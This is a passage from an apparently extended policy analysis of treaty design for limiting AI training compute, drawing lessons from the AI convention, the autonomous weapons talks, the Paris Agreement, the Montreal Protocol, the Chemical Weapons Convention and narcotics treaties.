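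The case is weaker on security. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its work, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security systems. European governments would probably have wanted these exemptions even if the United States had not taken part.

The flexible terms attracted signatures but few ratifications. At least 17 parties have signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU, which counts as one party. In September 2026 only the EU had deposited a ratification, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's summary of an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four states had ratified that September, it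 could not have entered into force before January 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far governments have mostly used it to show that they support regulating AI. Signing improves their reputation somewhat and does not require them to change their laws straight away. Jimoh attributes the delay in ratification partly to slow domestic approval, which may need a vote in parliament, agreement among ministries or new legislation. The EU could move first because it already had the AI Act to carry out its duties.

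Jimoh also thinks that governments are wary of the Conference of the Parties, a body of all the members that would start work once the convention took effect. It would interpret the text and monitor how parties applied it, but could not punish them. Over time, it could create shared expectations about what counts as compliance. A government that sees AI as a matter of industry and security may not want that, especially if its competitors have not accepted the same duties.

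If Jimoh is right, softer wording could not have solved the problem, because governments were worried about what the duties might become later. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the soft wording, which exempts national security and most private activity, to limit the convention's effectiveness. A similar exemption for private companies in the Compute Agreement would leave out nearly everyone who trains the largest models.

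### The autonomous weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets a state decline a protocol, but its members decide by consensus, so that state can also block a new one for everyone else. This happened to some extent in November 2026, when the 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva to decide what to do about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

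States had been discussing AI weapons for more than a decade. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority at the conference initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

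The United States and Russia did not. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed to spend five years drafting them, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the final night. Supporters of a treaty first accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions" in place of a "protocol". They still presumed that the instrument would be a protocol, but then gave up that presumption too. At around two in the morning, the text called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly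 objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The parties then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the article's title blames both powers. But the specific objections reported in the article from the last hours came from Russia. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

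China's position is less clear. In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China did not vote against the resolution, and Løvold does not name it among the states that weakened the text in Geneva. Since 2018 China has said that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. It also had little need to object in Geneva, since Russian and American resistance was enough to stop a treaty.

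Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a legally binding instrument was still possible, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, used the same words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that he told reporters the work would clarify which weapons international law could prohibit and which it could only regulate. On this reading, states have moved from discussion to drafting.

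The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners saw a "watered-down mandate" and that Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said the conference was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can still veto any binding result.

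The critics seem closer to the truth, though "elaborate" is not necessarily a weak word. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" mattered more, because states that want binding rules now have to win that argument again in 2028, still under the consensus rule.

They could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008. Both treaties are strong, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Such a treaty may still discourage a weapon by stigmatizing it, but stigma would probably do little to limit AI training runs.

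### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines several of these methods. Each party chooses its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and missing that target does not in itself break the agreement. The binding duties are mostly procedural, such as submitting a new target every five years and reporting on progress. In the last hours of the negotiations, the American delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets, because a binding duty to cut emissions might have needed the Senate's consent.

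The Paris Agreement's flexible terms let President Obama join without a Senate vote. He and President Xi presented their countries' documents together in Hangzhou in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force two months later. It is the clearest case of such terms quickly bringing both of today's leading AI powers into a binding agreement.

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under article 28, no party could give notice until three years after the agreement had entered into force, and it then had to wait another year. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. According to Finke, no other party has left.

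The waiting period kept the United States in the agreement for more than three years after Trump decided to leave, but this did little for the climate, because he could drop Obama's policies without breaking any binding target. Other members have also been slow to meet their commitments. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

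A Senate vote might not have made American membership of the Paris Agreement much more durable. The Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement rests, and Trump ordered the government to leave that too in January 2026. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 votes to 2. NATO is an exception. Since December 2023, a statute has barred presidents from leaving the alliance without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested it.

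### How treaties let states leave

If a treaty has no provision on leaving, the Vienna Convention bars a party from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party can also seek to leave by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but the conditions are strict. Finke thinks they might be met if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members in AI.

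Most drafters settle this in the treaty text. The table gives the terms of several treaties in Finke's survey, which also includes the ozone treaties that no state has left.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least to the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many parties do not recognise it |
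| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with up to five more | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | The United States left twice |
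| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months, longer during a war | Nobody has left; no nuclear-armed state joined |

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. The arms control treaties from 1968 onwards let a party leave only if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party itself decides whether they have, so the condition mainly obliges it to give a reason. None of the treaties in the survey specifies how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end.

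Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement that limits the computing power in a training run. The figure is based on a hypothetical emergency in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, well under the year planned for the quickest gigawatt-scale projects. Four months' notice would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. Finke adds that if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, the agreement should have no withdrawal clause.

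This reasoning is about protecting members against an outsider, but a notice period also has to protect them against each other. If the United States gave notice, China would want enough time to prepare before American companies could exceed the limit. Under the Compute Agreement, a state could lawfully build large data centres while still a member, give notice when they were ready and start a forbidden run four months later. A rival without spare capacity probably could not catch up in that time. A year's notice would be safer against that danger.

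Drafters could set two notice periods for withdrawal, perhaps twelve months ordinarily and four if inspectors confirm that an outside state is building the capacity to exceed the limit. Inspections should continue throughout the notice period. If one leading power gives notice, the limit should end for both on the same day.

### Relaxing the limit together

A leading power may also refuse to join because it fears that a temporary limit will become permanent. Members can address this fear by agreeing in advance on a test for when to raise the limit for everyone, which Finke calls a relaxation condition. Unlike withdrawal, raising the limit this way gives no member a head start.

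Finke judges possible conditions by how well they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave members and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed expiry date is simple to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may be just as great when the date arrives, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents is also fairly easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident, and a good record with restricted systems would be little evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

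Of the possible conditions for lifting the limit, progress in making AI safe tracks the danger best, but experts disagree about what would count as progress. One possible test is whether a capable model can withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one company's system. None got harmful output on all ten test cases, but when the challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. An expert council could decide instead, though governments might be reluctant to join if the council could overrule them. Members could also keep the limit until a joint international AI project existed, but any state essential to the project could then prolong the limit by refusing to take part.

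Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

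A leading power might well find it easier to accept a limit that expires after five years unless members agree to extend it than to accept a permanent one. But a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition for an extension and let the agreement lapse, without having to withdraw. Drafters could instead keep the limit in force until the members agreed to change it, but then a government that was falling behind could block any relaxation, and the leader would again have reason to fear a permanent limit. A compromise would be to raise the limit by a small, fixed amount each year unless both leading powers agreed on something else.

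### Does easy exit make a treaty less durable?

Easy exit may encourage states to join an agreement but also make them more likely to leave. The Paris Agreement and the Kyoto Protocol both seem to fit this pattern. Canada left Kyoto in December 2012, shortly before the end of the period for meeting its target.

The length of the notice period seems to matter less than what a state loses by leaving. Members of the GATT could leave on 60 days' notice, the shortest period of any agreement discussed here, yet the United States stayed for 47 years. A state that left would have risked losing lower tariffs in other members' markets, which would have hurt its own exporters. By leaving the Paris Agreement, the United States lost little that its government valued. The Washington Naval Treaty had much stricter exit terms, which kept Japan in for more than a decade, but Japan gave notice about as early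 as the treaty allowed.

A state can also secretly violate a treaty while remaining a member, and a government that can cheat undetected has little use for the right to leave. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

There is less evidence that easy exit persuades states to join. States that refuse a treaty usually have larger objections than its exit clause. The right to leave at any time was one of the Senate's conditions for joining the World Court, so it mattered to some senators, but the Senate still refused after the members had granted it. Obama could join the Paris Agreement mainly because the targets were not binding, and he would probably have joined even if the notice period for leaving had been longer.

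Easy exit may discourage one of two rivals from joining an agreement. An American right to leave in four months makes the Compute Agreement safer for Washington but riskier for Beijing, which would have to restrain its companies knowing that the next president might withdraw. Beijing would probably ask for something in return or keep data centres ready for a race. The United States would have the same worry about China. Because leaving could quickly bring a military or commercial advantage, the agreement would resemble the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more than the GATT, unless members that left also lost something valuable, such as access to chips.

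## How treaties on substances brought producers in

The treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons and narcotics all restrict trade in the substances they control, so a state that stays outside can lose suppliers or customers. Almost every state, including the United States and China, now belongs to all three. The ozone treaty may be a less useful model for AI than its membership suggests, because the United States, which made the most of the chemicals, joined before any of the trade restrictions had taken effect and without being paid. China and India held out until the members offered money.

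### What the Montreal Protocol required

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these chemicals destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica.

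Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original text required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Developing countries that consumed little of these CFCs could delay each step by ten years.

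The protocol would take effect in January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Small countries therefore could not bring it into force by themselves. The United States consumed about 30 percent of the total, so the protocol could narrowly have taken effect without it, but not if both it and Japan had stayed out. The European Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December 1988, and the protocol took effect on schedule.

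Article 4 restricted trade with states outside the treaty. Within a year, each member had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Industrial members still could, but those exports from then on counted toward their own consumption limits.

Members also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members. They then had to consider whether to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that this was not practical. A non-member could escape the import bans by showing that it fully complied with the limits, so the bans pressed states to follow the limits more than to join the treaty.

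The drafters also made exceptions for particular states without naming them. One clause let a country count CFC plants it was already building if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, which had such plants in its five-year plan. Another clause let members of the European Community meet their consumption limits jointly.

### Adjustments and amendments

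Members can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. An adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it. Under the 1987 text, members were to seek consensus first. If that failed, two thirds of those voting could decide, as long as they represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Members have always reached consensus. Adding new chemicals or institutions requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

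The members used both methods at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect the following March. The amendment added more chemicals and a fund for developing countries. The members had planned for it to take effect in January 1992, but it did not have enough ratifications until that August. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a speaker's concern about the delay.

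A United Nations handbook from 1993 illustrates the difference between adjustments and amendments. The latest adjustments replace the old text, while the London amendment appears alongside it because only 65 parties had accepted the amendment. Later amendments left larger gaps. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) lists 196 parties to the protocol but only 160, not yet including China, to the amendment adopted in Beijing in 1999.

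### Why the United States joined early

The United States made more CFCs than any other single country, although the European Community's members together made more. In the negotiations, the United States sought cuts of up to 95 percent, while the Community at first wanted little more than a freeze. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in March 1988, and the following month the United States became the second country to ratify it, after Mexico.

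The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would gain about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. These totals depend heavily on how the agency valued a life and discounted the future, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the benefits had been only a fiftieth of the estimate.

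The United States, unlike the leader in the entry game, gave up little by joining and would have gained from making cuts even if no other country had followed. Other countries' cuts were worth about another $2.2 trillion to it, which was a good reason to want a treaty.

American companies also expected regulation at home. The government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1977, required the EPA to regulate substances that it reasonably expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency in 1984 for failing to go further, and the settlement set deadlines for the agency to decide whether to do so. Without a treaty, American manufacturers risked limits that their foreign competitors did not face.

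DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. It cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely and buyers had no reason to pay more for a replacement. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. It said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

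The timing of DuPont's decisions only partly supports the popular explanation that it wanted the treaty so that it could sell patented substitutes at a higher price. The company backed a limit on the growth of CFCs, not the deep cuts that American negotiators were seeking. In early March 1988, its chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. About three weeks later, after an international panel of scientists had reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

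DuPont could also afford to change its position, since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. A cap on training runs would affect the main business of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The American government was also divided. Some of President Reagan's officials opposed a strong treaty, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan sided with the negotiators in June 1987. The cost-benefit case was therefore strong enough to prevail in an administration that generally disliked regulation, though it probably helped that companies already expected new rules.

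### What China and India held out for

In the 1980s, China and India had more than a third of the world's people but used only a small share of its CFCs, and their industries were growing. Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010) reports that China had twelve CFC factories and India had four by 1989. It also cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the Montreal Protocol's terms for developing countries.

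Both governments argued that industrial countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. In the 1987 text, the parties promised to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, but they named no amount and set up no fund. India also feared that its manufacturers would come to depend on replacement chemicals that only Western companies could make. Two thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses, and according to Pfluger the government was not sure how to find them.

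The United States opposed a new fund until June 1990, when it gave way after British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and others urged President George H. W. Bush to reconsider. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that China's delegates had just estimated their country's costs at about $40 million over the first three years. The United States then demanded a permanent seat on the body that would spend the money, because it would provide a quarter of the fund. Malaysia accused the United States of "environmental colonialism", and India said it would not sign unless industrial countries accepted conditions they opposed, according to the newspaper.

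UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out the deal that followed in London. A Multilateral Fund would pay developing members' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of giving up the chemicals. It would start with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The report does not name these countries, but the head of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, told the meeting that two of the nations still outside the protocol had over a third of the world's people. Britain likewise offered at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

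When China joined the ozone treaty in 1991, the members raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard 1991, the record of the British parliament). The extra $40 million matched China's own estimate of its costs. Like the World Court's members in 1929, they had made part of their offer conditional on the hold-out's joining.

Seven industrial and seven developing countries would run the fund, and any vote needed a majority of each group, so neither group could outvote the other. The United States was among the first fourteen, but the text gave it no permanent seat. Its yearly share was about $13 million, tiny compared with the benefits the EPA expected. Washington also wanted to avoid setting a precedent for climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times. UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up the fund, therefore says that it is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental problems.

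India got less than it wanted on technology. The amended text only obliges industrial countries to take "every practicable step" towards transferring the best substitutes on fair terms, although Pfluger describes it as requiring the transfer. A separate clause gives developing countries more protection by letting them notify the treaty's secretariat if they cannot meet their limits because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The members then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they have met to consider its case.

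The members started paying before the amendment took effect, through an interim fund that they set up by a decision of their meeting. The fund began work in January 1991. Waiting for the amendment would have delayed it, because by June 1991 only two parties had ratified the amendment, according to UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). Contributions were also late, and the fund had received just $12.7 million.

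At the end of the London meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. Pfluger writes that both countries signed that month, but UNEP's list shows that China joined the protocol and the London amendment on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. In August 1990, before India joined, its government told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that joining would cost the government nothing because the fund was expected to pay for the switch.

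The effects of the money and the trade bars are hard to separate. Pfluger considers payments the main reason China and India joined, with the threat to trade also important for India. The dates broadly fit this view. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members from January 1990, and that alone did not bring in either country. But the London amendment also barred all members, rich or poor, from exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993, and both countries joined before then. China also had a commercial reason to join beyond the fund, because it wanted to keep exporting refrigerators.

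China's environmental agency also stood to gain from joining. It was short of money and influence, and administering the fund's projects gave it more of both. Its Indian counterpart saw the phase-out as expensive and unpopular, which may help explain why India took a year longer to accept the same offer.

The payments were slower and smaller than India had hoped. In 1992 the members put the permanent fund's budget at $113 million for 1993 and between $340 million and $500 million for the next three years, according to UNEP. But *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that by the middle of 1995 India had received just over $10 million of the $2 billion it expected to need from the fund for the phase-out. India stayed in the treaty, and the fund has since approved projects worth several billion dollars across the developing world.

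### The Kigali amendment

The substitutes for CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In October 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali to phase them down. The amendment took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022, more than a year after China joined.

Congress had already required similar cuts in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The act required the EPA to reduce the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. When the Senate voted on the amendment in September 2022, joining required little more of American companies than the act already did. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, two more than the 67 it would have needed if every senator had voted.

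Manufacturers wanted to ratify because they had invested in newer chemicals and hoped to sell them abroad. The amendment also bans trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033, so they would eventually have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. In this case the ban probably did help persuade the United States to join, although it was still more than a decade away and the domestic law had removed most of the cost of joining. Special terms for one member can quickly become a grievance for another, and the Senate added a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country under the protocol.

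The same order could be useful for the Compute Agreement. Congress could first require companies to report or limit large training runs, and the Senate could then vote on a treaty extending those rules to China. But Congress passed the HFC law largely because companies supported it, and AI companies may not support a limit on their largest models.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it lets international inspectors into military sites and commercial plants. The United States signed it in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until 1997. The American chemical industry was among the treaty's strongest supporters.

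The American chemical industry had a commercial reason to support joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bars members from trading the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and three years after it took effect, the ban would extend to a longer list, including ingredients of pesticides, plastics and inks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby in Washington, estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. This was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, but the companies did not make chemical weapons and so gained nothing from staying out.

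American chemists and manufacturers had taken the opposite side in the 1920s. They helped defeat the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a ban on using chemical weapons, in the Senate, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. The protocol's lack of trade restrictions cannot fully explain the difference, because gas was also a much larger part of American military planning in the 1920s than it was by the 1990s.

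The convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, but none had to come from the United States or Russia. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, which set the start date as 29 April 1997. If the Senate had not acted by then, the United States would have been outside a working treaty, with no seat on its governing council and no American inspectors. The three-year countdown to the wider trade ban would also have begun.

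The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted for it, as did 29 of the 55 Republicans. The industry's support probably mattered most to business-minded Republicans, but they also had other reasons to vote for it. Senior military officers supported the convention, and Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, endorsed it the day before the vote. A 1985 law already required the Defense Department to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the convention mainly obliged other countries to do the same.

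Supporters also had to accept 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from sending samples they collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Another required a search warrant when an owner refused to let inspectors in. Opponents wanted one condition that would make the United States wait for Russia to ratify and another that would make it wait for China and several other states, but the Senate voted to remove both. China deposited its ratification on 25 April, the same day as the United States, although its Standing Committee had approved it about four months earlier, so Beijing may well have been waiting for Washington.

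In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the convention. It repeated the ban on sending samples abroad and let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach. Inspections of American commercial plants did not begin until 2000 because the government was slow to issue the rules for them. Other members complained that their own companies had been carrying the burden of inspections.

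The Chemical Weapons Convention gained the United States as a member but accepted weaker inspections there. The loss seems tolerable for chemical weapons, since a president has little reason to protect a forbidden stockpile that the military no longer wants. A president's power to keep inspectors out would be much more damaging in the Compute Agreement, because a president could use it to close off the data centres that mattered most to Beijing.

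The convention now has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which argues that such agreements attract members partly by sharing benefits, such as help with peaceful uses of chemistry. Such help would not have tempted the United States, which already had a very advanced chemical industry. The trade bars have also failed to bring in Egypt, Israel and North Korea, presumably because they care more about security than about trading a few chemicals.

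### Narcotics

Germany was a leading manufacturer of morphine and cocaine when twelve states agreed on the International Opium Convention in The Hague in 1912. It feared that production would move to countries that had not joined, so it insisted that the convention not take effect until dozens of other states had signed. The concern was reasonable, but the condition made it unlikely that the convention would take effect soon. Few governments had ratified it when the First World War began, and in 1915 a handful, including the United States and China, started applying it among themselves.

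The peace settlement ended the delay. Under article 295 of the Treaty of Versailles, any state that ratified the treaty also ratified the opium convention and then had twelve months to pass the necessary laws. Germany had lost the war and could not realistically refuse. Britain and France became bound the same way, but they had helped write the peace terms and were by then willing to control the drugs.

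Article 295 did not bind the United States or China, because neither ratified the Treaty of Versailles, but both had accepted the opium convention before the war. Switzerland, which also had an important drug industry, joined only in 1925, and Turkey stayed out until the early 1930s. As controls tightened in western Europe, manufacturers opened factories in Istanbul, much as Germany had warned in 1912.

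The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs replaced most of the earlier treaties in 1961. The United States at first stayed out because it thought the text was too weak on countries that grew opium, but it joined in 1967. It then pushed for stronger rules, which states adopted in a 1972 protocol. The protocol, which took effect in 1975, gave more power to the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the trade.

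A state that joins the 1961 convention today normally joins the version amended in 1972, but existing parties could keep the original text. Afghanistan became the world's largest source of illegal opium while bound only by the original text, and it accepted the amendments only in 2015. Stricter wording would probably have made little difference there, since the government did not control much of the land where farmers grew poppies.

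Parties to the 1961 convention can add a new drug without amending the treaty. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes the change, and WHO experts assess how harmful and addictive the drug is. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes on the WHO's recommendation. A simple majority is enough, and the result binds every party, including those with no seat on the commission. A party can ask another UN body to review the decision, but it cannot opt out.

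In December 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the strictest list of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. The United States voted in favour and China against, but the result bound both. The stakes were low, since cannabis remained under control and each country could keep stricter laws. Neither government would likely let a two-vote majority decide how large its companies' AI training runs could be.

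A producer can still leave the 1961 convention if it dislikes the rules. Bolivia did so in 2012 because the convention required it to end the traditional chewing of coca leaf. It rejoined a year later with a reservation that allowed the practice at home. Blocking the reservation required objections from at least a third of the parties, and only fifteen objected. Bolivia got an exception that the members had earlier refused to add to the text.

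### What worked on each producer

| Regime | Who was reluctant? | Which lever worked? | Did the leading producer need persuading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | The European Community and the Soviet Union | Smaller cuts than Washington wanted, and clauses that suited their industries | No; the United States wanted stronger limits |
| Ozone, 1990–92 | China and India | Mainly the fund, supported by trade bars | No; the United States had already joined and paid into the fund |
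| Kigali amendment | The United States, for a time | A domestic law first, then industry's interest in export markets | Yes, but the law had removed most of the cost |
| Chemical weapons | The US Senate | Trade bars that won over industry, a deadline and conditions on inspections | Yes, but its military was already giving the weapons up |
| Opium convention | Germany, among others | The peace terms after its defeat | Yes, and it had little choice |

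The Chemical Weapons Convention is only loosely comparable to the other regimes, because the American companies that lobbied for it made ordinary chemicals rather than the weapons themselves. The convention's trade bans also covered some of those chemicals, so U.S. membership protected the companies' sales.

### Does the ozone treaty show how to win over a dominant state?

The United States ratified the ozone treaty in April 1988, before the treaty was in force, before members had to ban any imports and two years before they agreed on the fund for payments. It also became the fund's largest contributor. This history weakens the argument that, because the ozone treaty used payments and trade bars and brought in every important producer, the same tools could bring the United States into a treaty on AI.

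The payments were for countries that had not yet built large CFC industries but might, and so could undermine the treaty later. These countries were poor enough that a few tens of millions of dollars affected their decision whether to join. Pfluger concludes that ozone was an unusual problem and that the same approach is unlikely to work where nobody can define affordable payments and balance them with a credible threat to restrict trade. This is probably right for most later producers, and even more so for a dominant state, which could cost far more to compensate.

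The trade bars also seem to have assured American companies that factories in non-member countries could not take over the business they were giving up, which may have made the treaty easier to sell in Washington. But in that role the bars protected a state that already wanted to join, rather than forcing a reluctant one to change its mind.

The European Community is a better test, since it produced more CFCs than the United States and resisted strong limits in 1987. It joined after negotiators settled on a 50 percent cut instead of 95 percent. It also faced some trade pressure, because in early 1987 some American senators had proposed restricting imports from countries that did not control CFCs. By 1990 the evidence on ozone loss was stronger, and the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out. The Community was by then asking for faster cuts than the members would accept.

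This sequence would be harder to repeat with AI. As scientists learned more about CFCs, the case for giving them up grew stronger and substitutes became cheaper. New evidence about AI could make governments more worried, but it could also make the most powerful systems look more valuable, which would give governments more reason to leave an agreement.

The chemical weapons case is better evidence that trade bars can get the United States to join a treaty. They worked when most of its large trading partners were joining, and when its organised chemical industry would lose sales if the country stayed out and give up very little if it joined. A limit on training runs would give AI companies a harder choice, because they might rather lose foreign customers than stop work on their most capable models.

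The closest AI equivalent to the American position on ozone in 1987 would be an official estimate that limiting American training runs was worth the cost even if China ignored the limit. No American administration has published such an estimate, and it would be difficult to support because a Chinese system could cause a catastrophe however careful American companies were.

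## What changes when the limit is on compute or training runs

The ozone treaty could limit CFCs by weight because a tonne does the same damage whoever makes it and in whatever year. Advanced AI has no equally stable quantity to limit. Drafters could limit chips, the training runs that companies carry out on them, or the resulting models. Each differs from a chemical in ways that affect what a state commits to by joining.

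### Chips, training runs and trained models

Chips are goods that have to be made in a factory. Inspectors can count them and customs officers can seize them, although smugglers will get some through. A training run uses chips, but no goods cross a border when a company trains a model on chips it rents abroad. A trained model is information, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the leading openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

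| Question | CFCs | AI chips | Training runs | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes, by weight | Yes, by number and speed | Only with access to the data centre or its records | Not reliably, since copies may be anywhere |
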